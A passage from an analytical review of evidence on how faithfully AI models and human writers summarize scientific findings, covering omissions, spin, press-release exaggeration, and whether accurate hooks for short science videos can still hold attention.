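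Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, give a more general version of this defense. They treat the conditions under which a finding holds as part of the finding, so a claim that omits them is a different claim. They write the value of a summary of length L as V(L) = R(L) · U(L) / C(L), where R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, U is whether anyone can safely act on the text, and C is the attention it takes to read. Shortening a summary at first reduces C faster than R, so its value rises. Below some length, which depends on the reader and the question, the conditions no longer fit, and both U and the summary's value collapse. The formula is a way of thinking and isn't based on measurements, but it implies that the detail a 150-word script needs depends on its purpose. A script that helps a researcher decide whether to open a paper can be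 much cruder than one that a nurse might use to plan her breaks.

Spitale and Germani also consider what they see as the strongest objection to their own view, that people who don't read a compressed summary will usually read nothing. The objection is especially strong for short video, because most viewers weren't looking for the finding. Still, a viewer who never hears about the nap study is better off than one who comes away with a false belief about it.

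Grawitch seems right that the percentages do not measure how many summaries would mislead. The true share could be lower, because many of the changes are harmless, or higher, because the coding does not count invented mechanisms, missing comparisons or changes that make an already broad claim broader. The study does establish that these models readily dropped the past tense and the quantities from medical conclusions. For a script, that matters most when viewers could have used the lost detail to tell whether the finding applied to them.

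### What newer models do

It is unknown whether current models still overgeneralize at anything like the 2025 rates. Newer models have replaced all ten that the study tested, and no published study appears to have repeated its coding on models from late 2025 or 2026. Spitale and Germani still relied on the 2025 figures in October 2026. Grawitch came closest to a repeat in a footnote, where he reports trying the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He did not reliably see the broadening, but he used a single article and calls the test anecdotal. The study also left out Google's Gemini models, one of which writes PaperTok's scripts.

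Tests of faithfulness in general are more up to date. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The material ranged from popular science to Chinese fiction and European law. People rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing the source of each. The human summaries led by between 0.17 and 0.51 points on faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT and Claude led on coherence. The gap in faithfulness is modest, and viewers are likely to miss it because a text that flows well gives them no reason to doubt it.

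When automatic checkers compared each claim in the popular-science summaries only with the source, the human-written summaries scored below the models' average. They did better once the checkers could consult outside knowledge. By the definitions used for scripts, the human writers were less faithful than the models but more accurate. Liu and colleagues think human writers more often add true background on purpose, while models more often make up what they add.

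Some comparisons favor people, but *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, a small exploratory study, found that LLM summaries had about as many errors as human annotators' summaries and more often included comments on the quality of the research.

Invented details now seem fairly rare, at least in AI summaries of abstracts and technical papers. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) examined a newsletter that uses small OpenAI models to summarize clinical trials for physicians. They checked seven items in each of 30 summaries from September and October 2025 against the abstracts. The comparison treatment was wrong or invented in two summaries, the sample size in one and the main outcome in one. The other four items, including the patients and the treatment, had no such errors.

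In *SciZoom* (2026), two annotators checked 223 LLM-written statements about the contributions of 50 machine-learning papers. The papers fully supported 92% of the statements and partly supported the other 8%, which is where a slightly broadened claim would tend to fall. In the same project, models summarized papers at several levels of compression. An automatic check found contradictions between the levels in at most 0.4% of cases, but summaries that agree with each other can still share a mistake about the paper.

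Omission is a bigger problem than invention. When Zorcic and colleagues used the prompt "Summarize this abstract", only 44.8% of the summaries gave the correct sample size, counting a missing number as a failure. A longer prompt that listed the details to include raised this to 85.4%, and raised the share that correctly described the comparison groups from 75.8% to 94.7%. The models were old, and a single reviewer checked the summaries. Even so, naming the details worked much better than the general demand for accuracy did in the 2025 study, perhaps because a model can follow a list item by item.

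A one-sentence summary has much less room for such details than those summaries had, and the largest test of that format provides little evidence about scope. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, had five models summarize 35,621 biomedical abstracts and compared the results with researchers' own summaries, which averaged 25 words, slightly more than one PaperTok scene. Only Gemma 3 came close to the length it was given, averaging 29 words, while the worst model, Qwen3, averaged 153. The models also stayed closer to the abstract's vocabulary, with 33–40% of their words not occurring in the abstract, compared with about 46% for the researchers.

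Keeping the paper's words made the summaries harder to read. By one standard formula, the researchers' sentences suited someone with about 15 years of schooling, and the models' sentences suited someone with 18 to 24. (The prompt asked for notes for a scholarly bibliography, so this doesn't test how simply the models can write.) Shared vocabulary also doesn't guarantee a faithful claim, because replacing "was" with "is" can change the claim while changing only one word. Scores based on word overlap also reward copying. In a pilot by Jaaouine and King (2025), *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, summaries overlapped more with the abstract when the prompt repeated sentences from it, even sentences picked at random.

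*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) is a rare test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind PaperTok. Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each summarized 200 clinical trials for clinicians, patients and payers, and an automatic checker scored all 1,800 summaries for faithfulness. Giving the models access to a database of medical research raised the average score by 0.013. With so many summaries, that increase is statistically significant but probably too small for a reader to notice.

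### When the paper itself exaggerates

All of these tests compare summaries with the source, and many use only its abstract, which is a weakness if the abstract oversells the study. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), an LLM judged how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, it usually rated the wording as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. The test covered only one model and one publisher's journals, but it implies that a tool that reads only abstracts may sound too certain even when it repeats them accurately.

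Abstracts often contain spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, for example by drawing attention away from a main result that showed no clear benefit. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found spin in about 60% of abstracts of trials whose main result was not statistically significant. In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, an LLM judged 44.6% of 663 psychiatric abstracts to have possible or probable spin.

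Yun and colleagues tested whether LLMs pass on spin, using 30 cancer trial abstracts that contained it and a version of each that researchers had rewritten without spin for an earlier study. One trial compared two treatments, A and B, for advanced breast cancer in 400 women. The disease progressed at an 8% lower rate with A than with B, but the plausible range ran from 26% lower to 14% higher, so the trial showed no clear difference. The original abstract still concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results "slightly favoring" it. The rewritten version says that A "was not more effective". It also gives the death rates, 35.4% with A and 33.5% with B, which the original leaves out.

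The team asked 22 LLMs to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, they rated the version with spin 3.38 points higher than the version without it. For human experts in the earlier study, the difference was only 0.71 points.

The models then rewrote every abstract in plain language for a fifth-grader. The results averaged 208 tokens, or roughly 155 words, about as long as a PaperTok script, although they had no hook and weren't written for video. Three LLMs rated the simplified versions on the same scale and scored benefit 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. These differences were close to those for the abstracts themselves, so the simplified versions kept the spin. In a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, where GPT-4o had removed the spin, the differences were smaller, at 0.8 to 1.7 points.

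Yun and colleagues used LLM judges rather than lay readers to rate the summaries. These judges are easily swayed, so they may overstate the effect on people. It is also unclear whether the models amplified the spin or merely kept it, though keeping it would be enough to mislead people. For example, the script line "This drug works at least as well as the old one, and maybe a little better" matches the breast cancer abstract's conclusion almost word for word. A checker comparing the two would have little reason to object, even though the trial did not show what the line claims. A faithful summary of that abstract also could not include the death rates, because the abstract omits them.

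Models can often detect spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, though the average across all 22 models was 67%. Asking the models to look for spin before rating the treatment cut the average difference from 3.38 points to 1.14. The team did not try this with the plain-language summaries, so it is unknown whether it would make scripts more accurate. PaperTok is well placed to try it, since its model gets the whole PDF and can compare the paper's conclusion with its numbers.

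## Do professional science writers do better?

Part of a press officer's job is to compare a paper's conclusion with its numbers. From December 2023, the press team of the journal *Science* spent a year testing how much of that job ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, could do. Eisenstadt, a senior writer on the team, led the trial. In *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* (2025), she concludes that the chatbot did not meet the team's standards.

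### A year of summaries at *Science*

Every week, the team sends reporters summaries of forthcoming papers from *Science* and its sister journals. The summaries are 250 to 350 words long, about twice the length of a PaperTok script. They open with the most important finding, then cover the background, the methods and a conclusion. The writers avoid words like "groundbreaking" because all research builds on earlier work.

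The trial covered 64 papers that the team had already summarized. The writers nominated the papers, in some cases because they looked difficult. Difficult papers included ones that were full of jargon, involved patients, or were controversial, like one on Facebook and elections. ChatGPT Plus wrote three summaries of each paper, one from each of three prompts. One prompt asked for a general summary in everyday language, another asked for a more precise summary that a high school student could follow, and the last set out the team's own template. The writer who had covered the paper compared ChatGPT's versions with the published one.

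On a scale of 1 to 5, the summaries averaged 2.26 for whether they could run alongside the team's own and 2.14 for how compelling they were. In the Grammar Girl podcast interview *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*, Eisenstadt calls the scores "not too bad". She wouldn't have dismissed the summaries outright, but they needed more editing than she thought worthwhile.

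Neither score measures faithfulness. Eisenstadt describes some bad errors. One summary was so far off that a colleague asked whether she had given ChatGPT the right paper, and in another, ChatGPT started discussing bacteria in the brain. These examples don't show how often the model failed this badly. Hype evidently didn't make the summaries compelling to these readers, who scored them low on that measure even though ChatGPT called studies "groundbreaking" so often that the team eventually told it to stop.

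### The obesity headline

The ChatGPT error that alarmed Eisenstadt most was the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds," which she discusses in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, an interview with a former *Science* journalist. She says that the study found only a correlation, and that confusing correlation with causation is a beginner's mistake that ChatGPT made more than once.

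Xiao and colleagues published the study in *Science Advances* in September 2024. They linked a higher body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, in childhood to a higher risk of schizophrenia later. In adulthood, however, a higher BMI was linked to a lower risk of both schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Xiao and colleagues used Mendelian randomization, which relies on people inheriting gene variants more or less at random. Some variants are associated with a higher BMI. If people who carry them also develop schizophrenia more often, BMI may be the cause, because a person's habits can't have changed the genes they were born with. But this reasoning works only if the variants affect schizophrenia through BMI. If they also act on the brain in some other way, BMI may not be the cause.

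The headline makes an unqualified causal claim, and the paper more or less did too. According to HealthDay's *Childhood BMI Linked to Increased Risk for Schizophrenia* (2024), the analysis indicated a direct causal effect of childhood BMI, independent of adult BMI and lifestyle. HealthDay also quotes the researchers on the "long-term mental health consequences of childhood obesity", so the headline's switch from BMI to obesity has a basis in their words. The headline is therefore more faithful to the paper than Eisenstadt's account suggests. Its clearest failing as a summary is that it omits the adult result, a finding that would make most readers wonder whether weight is really the cause.

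Accuracy is a different matter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *High body mass index in childhood may be linked to increased risk* (2024), the statistician Erik Cobo objects to the word "effects" in the title of the paper it covers, because he would reserve the word for randomized experiments. He thinks the study should be treated as an idea for others to test. Mario Gutiérrez-Bedmar, a professor of preventive medicine, says the results support the conclusions but notes that the method does not measure BMI directly.

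A later paper, *The causal role of adiposity in mental illness* (Gao et al., 2026), pooled Mendelian randomization studies of body fat and mental illness. It found suggestive evidence that body fat affects the risk of schizophrenia, but the estimates were very imprecise and varied a lot between studies. "Increases" was therefore too strong, though "may increase" would have been defensible.

An editor could easily miss this. The headline is grammatical, plausible and on the right topic, and it doesn't show what kind of study it is based on. Eisenstadt says she would have had to read the entire paper, including the methods, to catch the problem, which would have taken longer than the time the model saved. Checking only the paper's title might have made things worse, because the word "effects" seems to confirm the headline. The spin in the breast cancer abstract poses the same difficulty.

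A script could cover the finding in one 20-word scene: "Genes linked to a higher childhood BMI also go with more schizophrenia. But is weight the cause? Nobody knows yet." The adult result would need a second scene.

### Transcribing and translating

Eisenstadt thinks the scores were low because ChatGPT could transcribe research, meaning restate a paper in simpler words, but could not translate it. Translating requires mastering the material, adapting it for an audience and preserving its meaning, which often means adding needed context.

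A transcription of the nap study might state that the nurses who napped averaged eight errors and the others nine. A translation would explain why it matters that the nurses chose whether to nap, and might add what earlier studies of shift workers had found. A strict faithfulness check would penalize including those studies if the paper didn't mention them.

The team also asked ChatGPT to summarize two related papers together. This requires finding a theme that connects them, but ChatGPT could focus on only one of the papers.

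The model did much better with review articles and perspectives, in which experts interpret a whole field. Eisenstadt plausibly suggests that the experts had already done the translating, so the model only had to transcribe the result. A simpler explanation may be that a review usually has no single sample size, comparison group or species of mouse to leave out, so the model had fewer chances to make the mistakes the writers were looking for. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

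If Eisenstadt is right, an AI system might write better scripts from a good human-written summary than from the paper itself, though the scripts would then depend on the quality of the summary. She thinks LLMs could have "a lot of potential for social media" and is curious how well they would condense the team's summaries, but the team hasn't tried it.

### Were the writers fair judges?

The writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT, a possible rival, and they were comparing them with their own work. Eisenstadt says nobody's job was at risk. She acknowledges the bias and says the team ran the trial for so long partly to balance it. But a longer trial mainly evens out differences between papers, and a bias shared by all the raters would remain even after a year.

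When the interviewer at The Last Word on Nothing suggested mixing the summaries and giving them to an independent judge, Eisenstadt gave two reasons for the team's design. The writers already had to produce several summaries a week, and someone who hasn't read the paper won't notice that a summary leaves out the sample size or fails to mention that the subjects were mice.

The second reason is good, but it doesn't rule out blinding. A colleague could have read each paper and then rated the human and AI summaries without labels. That would have taken more time, and the team's distinctive style might have revealed which summaries were human anyway.

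Another problem is that the score for fitting in with the team's output depends partly on how well ChatGPT imitated one template, so a summary could have scored poorly and still served the public well. The team never showed ChatGPT a finished example, while a newly hired writer would presumably read some old summaries first. Apart from the request to stop writing "groundbreaking", the prompts stayed the same all year, and Eisenstadt says they were closer to instructions for a person than for a model.

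The models are also old. Eisenstadt believes they were all from the GPT-4 generation, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Soon after her report came out, OpenAI published a much larger test, with more than 1,300 tasks from 44 fields and prompts that experts had written and repeatedly reviewed. Expert graders judged work by Claude, the best performer, to be at least as good as the human version 47.5% of the time. Some of the tasks involved science writing, but OpenAI did not report those results separately.

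Eisenstadt was not persuaded, because a model that does worse than a person about half the time still needs an editor. She also pointed out that graders may recognize a model's habits even without labels. Both points are fair, but the contest looks much closer from the 47.5% result than from the *Science* scores. The team does not plan to repeat its trial, but it has considered asking reporters to compare the two kinds of summary side by side.

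The trial is good evidence that ChatGPT Plus, with simple prompts, could not replace this team in 2024. It is weaker evidence that professionals are more accurate, because the writers scored only ChatGPT's summaries and nobody counted how often the team's own summaries claimed more than the papers did.

### How often people exaggerate

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) counted exaggerations in 462 human-written, health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article behind it and with any news stories that followed, 668 in all.

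The team looked for three kinds of exaggeration. The first was advice more direct than the paper's, such as telling readers to change a habit when the researchers had only hinted at it. The second was a stronger causal claim. The team ranked claims on a scale from "associated with" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases", and counted a release as exaggerated if its claim ranked higher than the paper's. The third was describing a study of animals, cells or simulations as though it were about people.

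In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with 348 press releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015.

| Exaggeration in the press release | 2011 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the paper | 40% | 51% |
| Stronger causal claim than in the paper | 33% | 27% |
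| Animal or laboratory result applied to people | 36% | 21% |

Each percentage is a share of only the releases where that kind of exaggeration was possible. For example, the 40% is 85 of the 213 cases in which the paper, the release or the news contained any advice. Those 85 are only 18% of all 462 releases.

The figures for advice are also the least reliable. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer added a warning not to eat too much of it, Bratton and colleagues would have had to count the warning as exaggerated advice, though many people would call it responsible. The animal figure probably fell because most of the universities had signed an agreement to be open about animal research in their press releases.

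News stories tended to match the releases. In the 2011 sample, 81% of stories exaggerated a causal claim when the release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. In the later sample, the figures for causal claims were almost the same, at 82% and 16%, but the pattern for advice disappeared. These are correlations, and something in the original paper could have led both the press officer and the journalist to exaggerate. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so many of them probably copied the claims.

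Scientists share the blame with press officers. They help draft most university releases and approve them before they go out, and Sumner and colleagues conclude that most of the responsibility lies with the scientists. This is a problem for PaperTok, which relies on the researcher to catch errors, because an author may like a version that makes her study sound important.

Exaggeration did not clearly increase news coverage. Among the releases from 2011 about correlations, 57% of those with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues describe found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Trials that deliberately alter the wording of a release test the effect of exaggeration better than either of these comparisons.

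### Rates depend on the definition

Readers don't consistently treat "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with" as different strengths of claim. The group therefore adopted a looser rule that counts only "can cause" and outright causal statements as overstatements of a correlation. This lowered the rate of causal overstatement in the same 2011 releases from 33% to 19%.

*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) used the looser rule to test whether press offices improved after the 2014 study drew attention to the problem. Causal overstatement fell from 28% of releases in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015. The sample had only 98 releases, and the true figure for 2014 could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 45%. The researchers accept that the drop may have been a fluctuation.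 Even so, the 13% rate suggests that a press release can be short and appealing without overstating cause.

The sample of 98 releases leaves out any whose journal article already overstated the evidence. This removed many releases, because about 40% of the 168 observational papers in the initial set made causal claims themselves.

None of these releases came from a team quite like the one at *Science*. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined the closest match, releases from prominent science and medical journals. Bratton and colleagues describe its results as broadly similar to those for universities. Working for a leading journal evidently doesn't prevent exaggeration, though the *Science* writers may be more careful than most.

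### Digests, press releases and posts

We can't tell whether people do better by comparing the 33% for causal claims in press releases with the 26–73% that Peters and Chin-Yee reported for three LLMs, because the two research groups counted different things. If the nap paper had stated its main result in the past tense, Peters and Chin-Yee would object to the present tense in "Nurses who nap make fewer errors", but Sumner and colleagues would accept the sentence because it claims only an association. Sumner and colleagues would object to "Napping cut the nurses' errors by 11%" because it turns the association into a cause, but Peters and Chin-Yee would accept it because it keeps the past tense and the quantity. A fair comparison would require the same coding for human and AI summaries of the same papers.

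It would also need the right kind of human writing. Expert digests such as *NEJM Journal Watch* set a high standard, because their writers have little reason to oversell a result.

A press release has to interest a busy reporter, and it promotes the institution that issues it. Scimex's release about Peters and Chin-Yee's own study is titled *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, which generalizes about all AI summaries, although the text refers to "some chatbots". A script's hook is under similar pressure to attract attention. But a good reporter can read the paper or call the researchers before the public sees anything, whereas a script goes straight to the viewer.

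Social media are even closer to the setting of a short script, and the standard there is probably lower. Bratton and colleagues cite a study of health news shared widely on social media, in which about half of the cases used causal language too strong for the evidence. That figure measures accuracy, not faithfulness, so it can't be compared directly with the press release figures. It also covers only popular news stories, not posts or videos in general.

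An AI-written script could therefore be worse than an expert digest, about as good as a university press release and better than much of what people share. In the most useful comparison, people who have read the papers would rate scripts about them by AI and by human creators without knowing who wrote which, but no one appears to have published such a study.

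## Does a dramatic hook have to cost accuracy?

The first line of an explainer script has to stop people from scrolling, and some writers think accuracy gets in the way. In *Tweetorial Hooks*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ten students write opening posts for explainer threads on Twitter. Two of them said that, in their own experience of the site, exaggeration, shock and potentially misleading information get clicks. One of the two then began an AI-written hook about cybercrime with a forecast that criminals would take $10.5 trillion over the internet by 2025.

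On the view that a dramatic hook must reduce accuracy, viewers stop scrolling for surprise, personal stakes and certainty. The typical finding is modest, concerns somebody else and comes with doubts, so a writer has to change it to make it surprising, personal and certain.

The opposing view is that a hook only has to make people curious, so it can mention something true and interesting about the study and hold back the rest. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a paper on clickbait in Spanish-language news, supports part of this by distinguishing clickbait from sensationalism, though the two often occur together. It defines clickbait as deliberately leaving out information to make readers curious, and treats sensationalism as a different way to increase traffic. Making people wait for an answer may annoy them, but it doesn't make a claim false, and anyone who keeps watching a short video gets the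 answer within a minute.

### Four hooks for one finding

The diabetes sentence that ChatGPT-4o turned into a causal claim is a good test case. It comes from *Modifiable risk factors and long term risk of type 2 diabetes* (2022), in which Yang, Qian and colleagues studied 4,275 American nurses with a history of gestational diabetes, a form that develops during pregnancy. Over a median of about 28 years, 924 of them developed type 2 diabetes.

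The researchers counted how many of five favorable factors each woman had: a body mass index below 25, a good diet, regular exercise, moderate drinking and not smoking. Women with none developed type 2 diabetes at a rate of 20 per 1,000 a year, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 for women with all five. The researchers concluded that each additional factor "was associated with" a lower risk.

These four hooks are invented illustrations, and all of them fit PaperTok's limit of 15 words.

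| Type | Hook | What it asserts or implies |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | "Every healthy habit you add cuts your risk of diabetes." | Habits cause the lower risk, any healthy habit will do, and the result applies to whoever is watching. |
| Question | "Could every healthy habit you add cut your risk of diabetes?" | The same effect, on the same broad audience, is a serious possibility. |
| Personal stakes | "Had diabetes while pregnant? Your habits now decide whether you get it again." | The result is about these women, but their habits settle the outcome. |
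| Faithful | "After diabetes in pregnancy, one group of women rarely got type 2. Who were they?" | Some of these women had a low rate of type 2 diabetes, for reasons not yet given. |

The causal hook is inaccurate in more than its verb. Women with exactly one favorable factor had almost the same risk as women with none, and clear differences began at two factors. The factors also weren't equally important. Women with a BMI of 30 or more had about 16 times the risk of women with a BMI below 23, while smoking on its own had no significant link to diabetes in this group.

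The phrase "healthy habit" in the hook also doesn't tell viewers that one of the five factors is moderate drinking. Viewers who then hear the full list might wrongly conclude that they should start drinking. Yang and colleagues point out that US dietary guidelines tell women who don't drink not to start.

ChatGPT-4o's summary has the same problems, since it refers to "every additional healthy lifestyle choice". Peters and Chin-Yee show that it also adds that the benefit holds "regardless of weight status or genetic predisposition". The study did find a downward trend in risk among women with a BMI of 25 or more, but having one, two or three of the other four factors did not clearly lower their risk compared with having none. Only women with all four had a clearly lower risk.

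Yang and colleagues say they "cannot presume causality", but they also cite a randomized trial, the Diabetes Prevention Program, that included 350 women with a history of gestational diabetes. A program of weight loss and exercise halved these women's risk of type 2 diabetes over three years, compared with a placebo. "Cuts your risk" goes beyond the nurses' study but is roughly accurate for weight loss and exercise in women like these. A script could make the causal claim honestly if it cited the trial, though that would make the script longer.

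The personal-stakes hook improves on the causal one by telling viewers whom the study was about. But the word "decide" makes a false promise. Five cases of type 2 diabetes occurred among women with all five factors, and in any given year about 98% of the women with none of them did not develop it. "Had diabetes while pregnant? Researchers followed 4,275 women who had it too" would keep the personal appeal without that promise.

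The faithful hook isn't dull, because the result behind it is dramatic. Two findings scenes could then supply the answer:

> "Women with all five healthy factors got type 2 diabetes about a twelfth as often as women with none. But the two groups may have differed in other ways too, so their habits may not be the whole reason."

The background scenes would have to name the factors, but nothing in the hook would need correcting. One researcher who tried PaperTok did accept a less exciting hook to get an accurate script. But the researcher was choosing among four ready-made options, so a hook that was both exciting and accurate may still have been possible.

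A twelvefold difference is unusual, though. The nap study found a difference of one error in nine, so a hook for it would have to rely on the setting or an open question. Writers will feel the most pressure to exaggerate when a result is weak, which is also when the case for faithful hooks is hardest to make.

### What makes people click

Most of the evidence on attention comes from headlines, because a website can show different versions to random visitors and count the clicks. Upworthy, an American publisher known for headlines often called clickbait, ran tens of thousands of such tests between 2013 and 2015, and the results are now public.

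Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, describe one of the company's early successes. A video first captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" drew 17 million views after Upworthy renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The second caption is coy, but it doesn't obviously exaggerate anything. (This was a single video and not an experiment, so other things may have helped it spread.)

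Firmer evidence comes from Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, who analyzed 8,977 of the headline experiments. They scored each headline's concreteness by averaging ratings of its words. "Tomato", for example, has the top rating of 5, and "idea" has 1.62. More concrete headlines got more clicks when the headlines in a test were mostly vague, but vaguer ones did better when most were concrete.

Holding back information therefore seems to work up to a point, which could explain why earlier research disagreed. Of nine published results comparing curiosity headlines with plain summaries, three favored the summaries, two favored curiosity and four were unclear. A hook such as "You won't believe what these women did" may tell people too little to interest them, while a full statement of the result leaves them nothing to find out. The faithful diabetes hook is somewhere in between. However, a concrete hook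 can still be inaccurate, as in "Two tomatoes a day cure diabetes."

Question headlines drew fewer clicks than statements on Upworthy. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examines 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. On average, the question lowered the share of people who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. The average headline in a sample of Upworthy's tests drew clicks from 1.33% of the people who saw it, so if the 417 tests were typical, questions lost about 9% of the clicks.

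This result counts against PaperTok's rule of turning statements into questions, which Cristobal and colleagues adopted partly to increase engagement, but it may not carry over to short videos. Upworthy's readers were deciding whether to click on a headline more than a decade ago, whereas TikTok viewers decide whether to leave a video that is already playing. The question headlines also differed in other wording from the headlines they were tested against, so the question form may not fully explain the result.

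The same paper had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, predict how many people would click on each headline. The model correctly predicted that questions would do worse, but it predicted a drop of only 0.045 points, about two-fifths of the actual drop. PaperTok uses its own model to rate hooks, partly on engagement, and shows researchers the highest-rated ones. Those ratings may be similarly unreliable predictors of what people do, and the PaperTok study didn't check them against viewing data.

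A hook can make viewers curious without misleading them. In the two experiments reported in *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (2026), people took a short test before deciding whether to read each chapter of an article. Those who learned that they had got only a third of the answers right were more likely to read the chapter than those who received no such information. They had a real gap in their knowledge, which the chapter could fill. A video can't test its viewers first, but its hook could be a question that the paper answers and most people can't.

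Plain wording also helps attract readers. In a survey experiment in *Reading dies in complexity*, people were more likely to select the simple version of a *Washington Post* headline than a complex one (odds ratio 2.83). A writer can presumably gain some attention without exaggerating, just by removing jargon.

### Hooks written by AI

Long and colleagues ran one of the first tests of AI-written hooks for science threads. They used a GPT-3 model, now several generations old, to write 270 hooks on 30 computing topics, such as autocomplete. Three people with training in communication and writing rated the hooks from 1 to 5 on how well they avoided jargon, included a relatable example and sparked curiosity. Hooks written from instructions alone averaged 2.93. Adding five examples of good hooks raised the average to 3.49. A more elaborate method, which worked step by step toward a personal anecdote,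 did no better, at 3.47.

The raters did not score accuracy. Their topics were general concepts rather than research findings, so there was no effect size or study population for the model to get wrong. The tool the ten students used had a different weakness. It made up personal stories for them. In the researchers' example, a user wanted to write about staying up late on Facebook, and the model set the story on "a quiet Friday night". That detail was wrong, so the user replaced it with a real experience. A researcher who kept such a story would open an accurate explanation with a small lie about herself.

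Still, opening a script with a relatable experience is promising because it doesn't require a claim about the result. The students rated their own performance at writing hooks 5.73 out of 7 with the tool, compared with 4.50 without it. These ratings measure the students' satisfaction and don't show whether readers would have kept reading.

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a model that rewrites neutral headlines using tactics such as curiosity or emotion, with a separate control that limits clickbait. The headlines tended to use exaggeration, emotional triggers and provocative questions when the control was off, but became more restrained and informative when it was on, while keeping the chosen tactic. This suggests a model can make a line more interesting without making it as sensational as possible. But a restrained line can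 still add something untrue, so a script would also need checking against the paper.

There is very little evidence about hooks in science videos. The TikTok study of 150 neuroscience videos that Cristobal and colleagues cite found that shorter videos lost fewer viewers, but that finding is about length, not the opening line. No published experiment appears to have tested different hooks on the same science video and measured both how long people watched and what they believed afterward, so nobody knows whether an accurate hook holds less attention than a dramatic one, or how much less.

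### Cautious press releases still made the news

Press releases provide the best test so far of whether caution reduces attention. For *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) collected 312 health-related releases from nine British press offices just before publication and randomly assigned each to one of four groups.

For one group of press releases, the researchers suggested changes to match the headline and main claims to the evidence. If a study found only a correlation, the suggested wording would be "drinking wine may increase cancer risk", while an experiment could keep a direct causal claim. For a second group, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both changes, and the last received only a harmless change of wording, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices were free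 to reject any suggestion.

News coverage hardly changed. Of the releases assigned to have their claims matched to the evidence, 55% led to at least one news story, the same as for the rest. Of the releases with the added sentence, 53% led to a story, compared with 56% of those without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The first of these results is weaker than it looks, because many press offices were already being careful. In the groups that received suggestions about claims, 76% of headlines matched the evidence, compared with 70% in the other groups. With so little difference in wording, the trial was unlikely to detect an effect on coverage. It tested the added sentence better, since 40% of the releases assigned to include one did so, compared with 17% of the others. Even there, the results are compatible with a loss of roughly six percentage points in coverage.

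Adams and colleagues also compared the releases by what they contained, regardless of group. Coverage was about the same whether or not the claims matched the evidence. Releases that explained what the study could show about cause were covered more often than those that didn't (66% versus 52%). This comparison isn't randomized, so the explanation may not be what attracted reporters. Perhaps the more careful press offices also had more newsworthy studies.

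Caution in the press releases often carried over into the news. When a release's headline matched the evidence, 60% of the news headlines did too, compared with 32% when it didn't. About 20% of news stories included a statement about cause and effect if the release had one, and almost none did otherwise. Adams and colleagues also cite research by Bott and others in which caveats made scientists seem less confident to readers but did not make the story less interesting.

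These results count against the idea that only certainty gets attention, and they fit the finding by Sumner and colleagues that exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage. But reporters read press releases as part of their job, while a viewer can leave after two seconds. The trial's cautious headlines also used only a word such as "may" rather than a long caveat, and the fuller explanation came later in the text. A script could follow the same pattern, with one cautious word in the hook and the limitation in a findings scene.

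### Does a question protect accuracy?

When PaperTok turns "AI causes X" into "Could AI cause X?", it adds "could" and makes the sentence a question. Adams and colleagues counted "could" as cautious wording, along with "may" and "might". Much of the protection may therefore come from "could", which works just as well in a statement. If question marks also reduce viewing, as they seem to have reduced clicks on Upworthy, "Healthy habits could cut the risk" might be as careful as a question and more engaging. Nobody seems to have tested this with scripts.

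People usually assume that a speaker has a reason for asking a question, so "Could X cause Y?" can imply a claim even though it literally asserts nothing. A viewer who hears the question hook about healthy habits can reasonably conclude that scientists looked for such an effect and found some sign of it. That conclusion would be about right for the diabetes study, since trials support part of the claim, but the same kind of hook would be misleading for a study with no result either way.

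A question can also contain a claim. In one example from the headline-rewriting system, the neutral headline reported that the footballer Harry Kane had broken a personal record. One rewrite was "Can Harry Kane's Unstoppable Form Breed a New Era of Success?" Readers have to accept that his form is "unstoppable" to consider whether it could bring a new era. "Which healthy habit protects you from diabetes?" has the same flaw, because it assumes that a habit does protect you. The faithful hook also assumes that one group of women rarely developed type 2 diabetes, but the study did find that.

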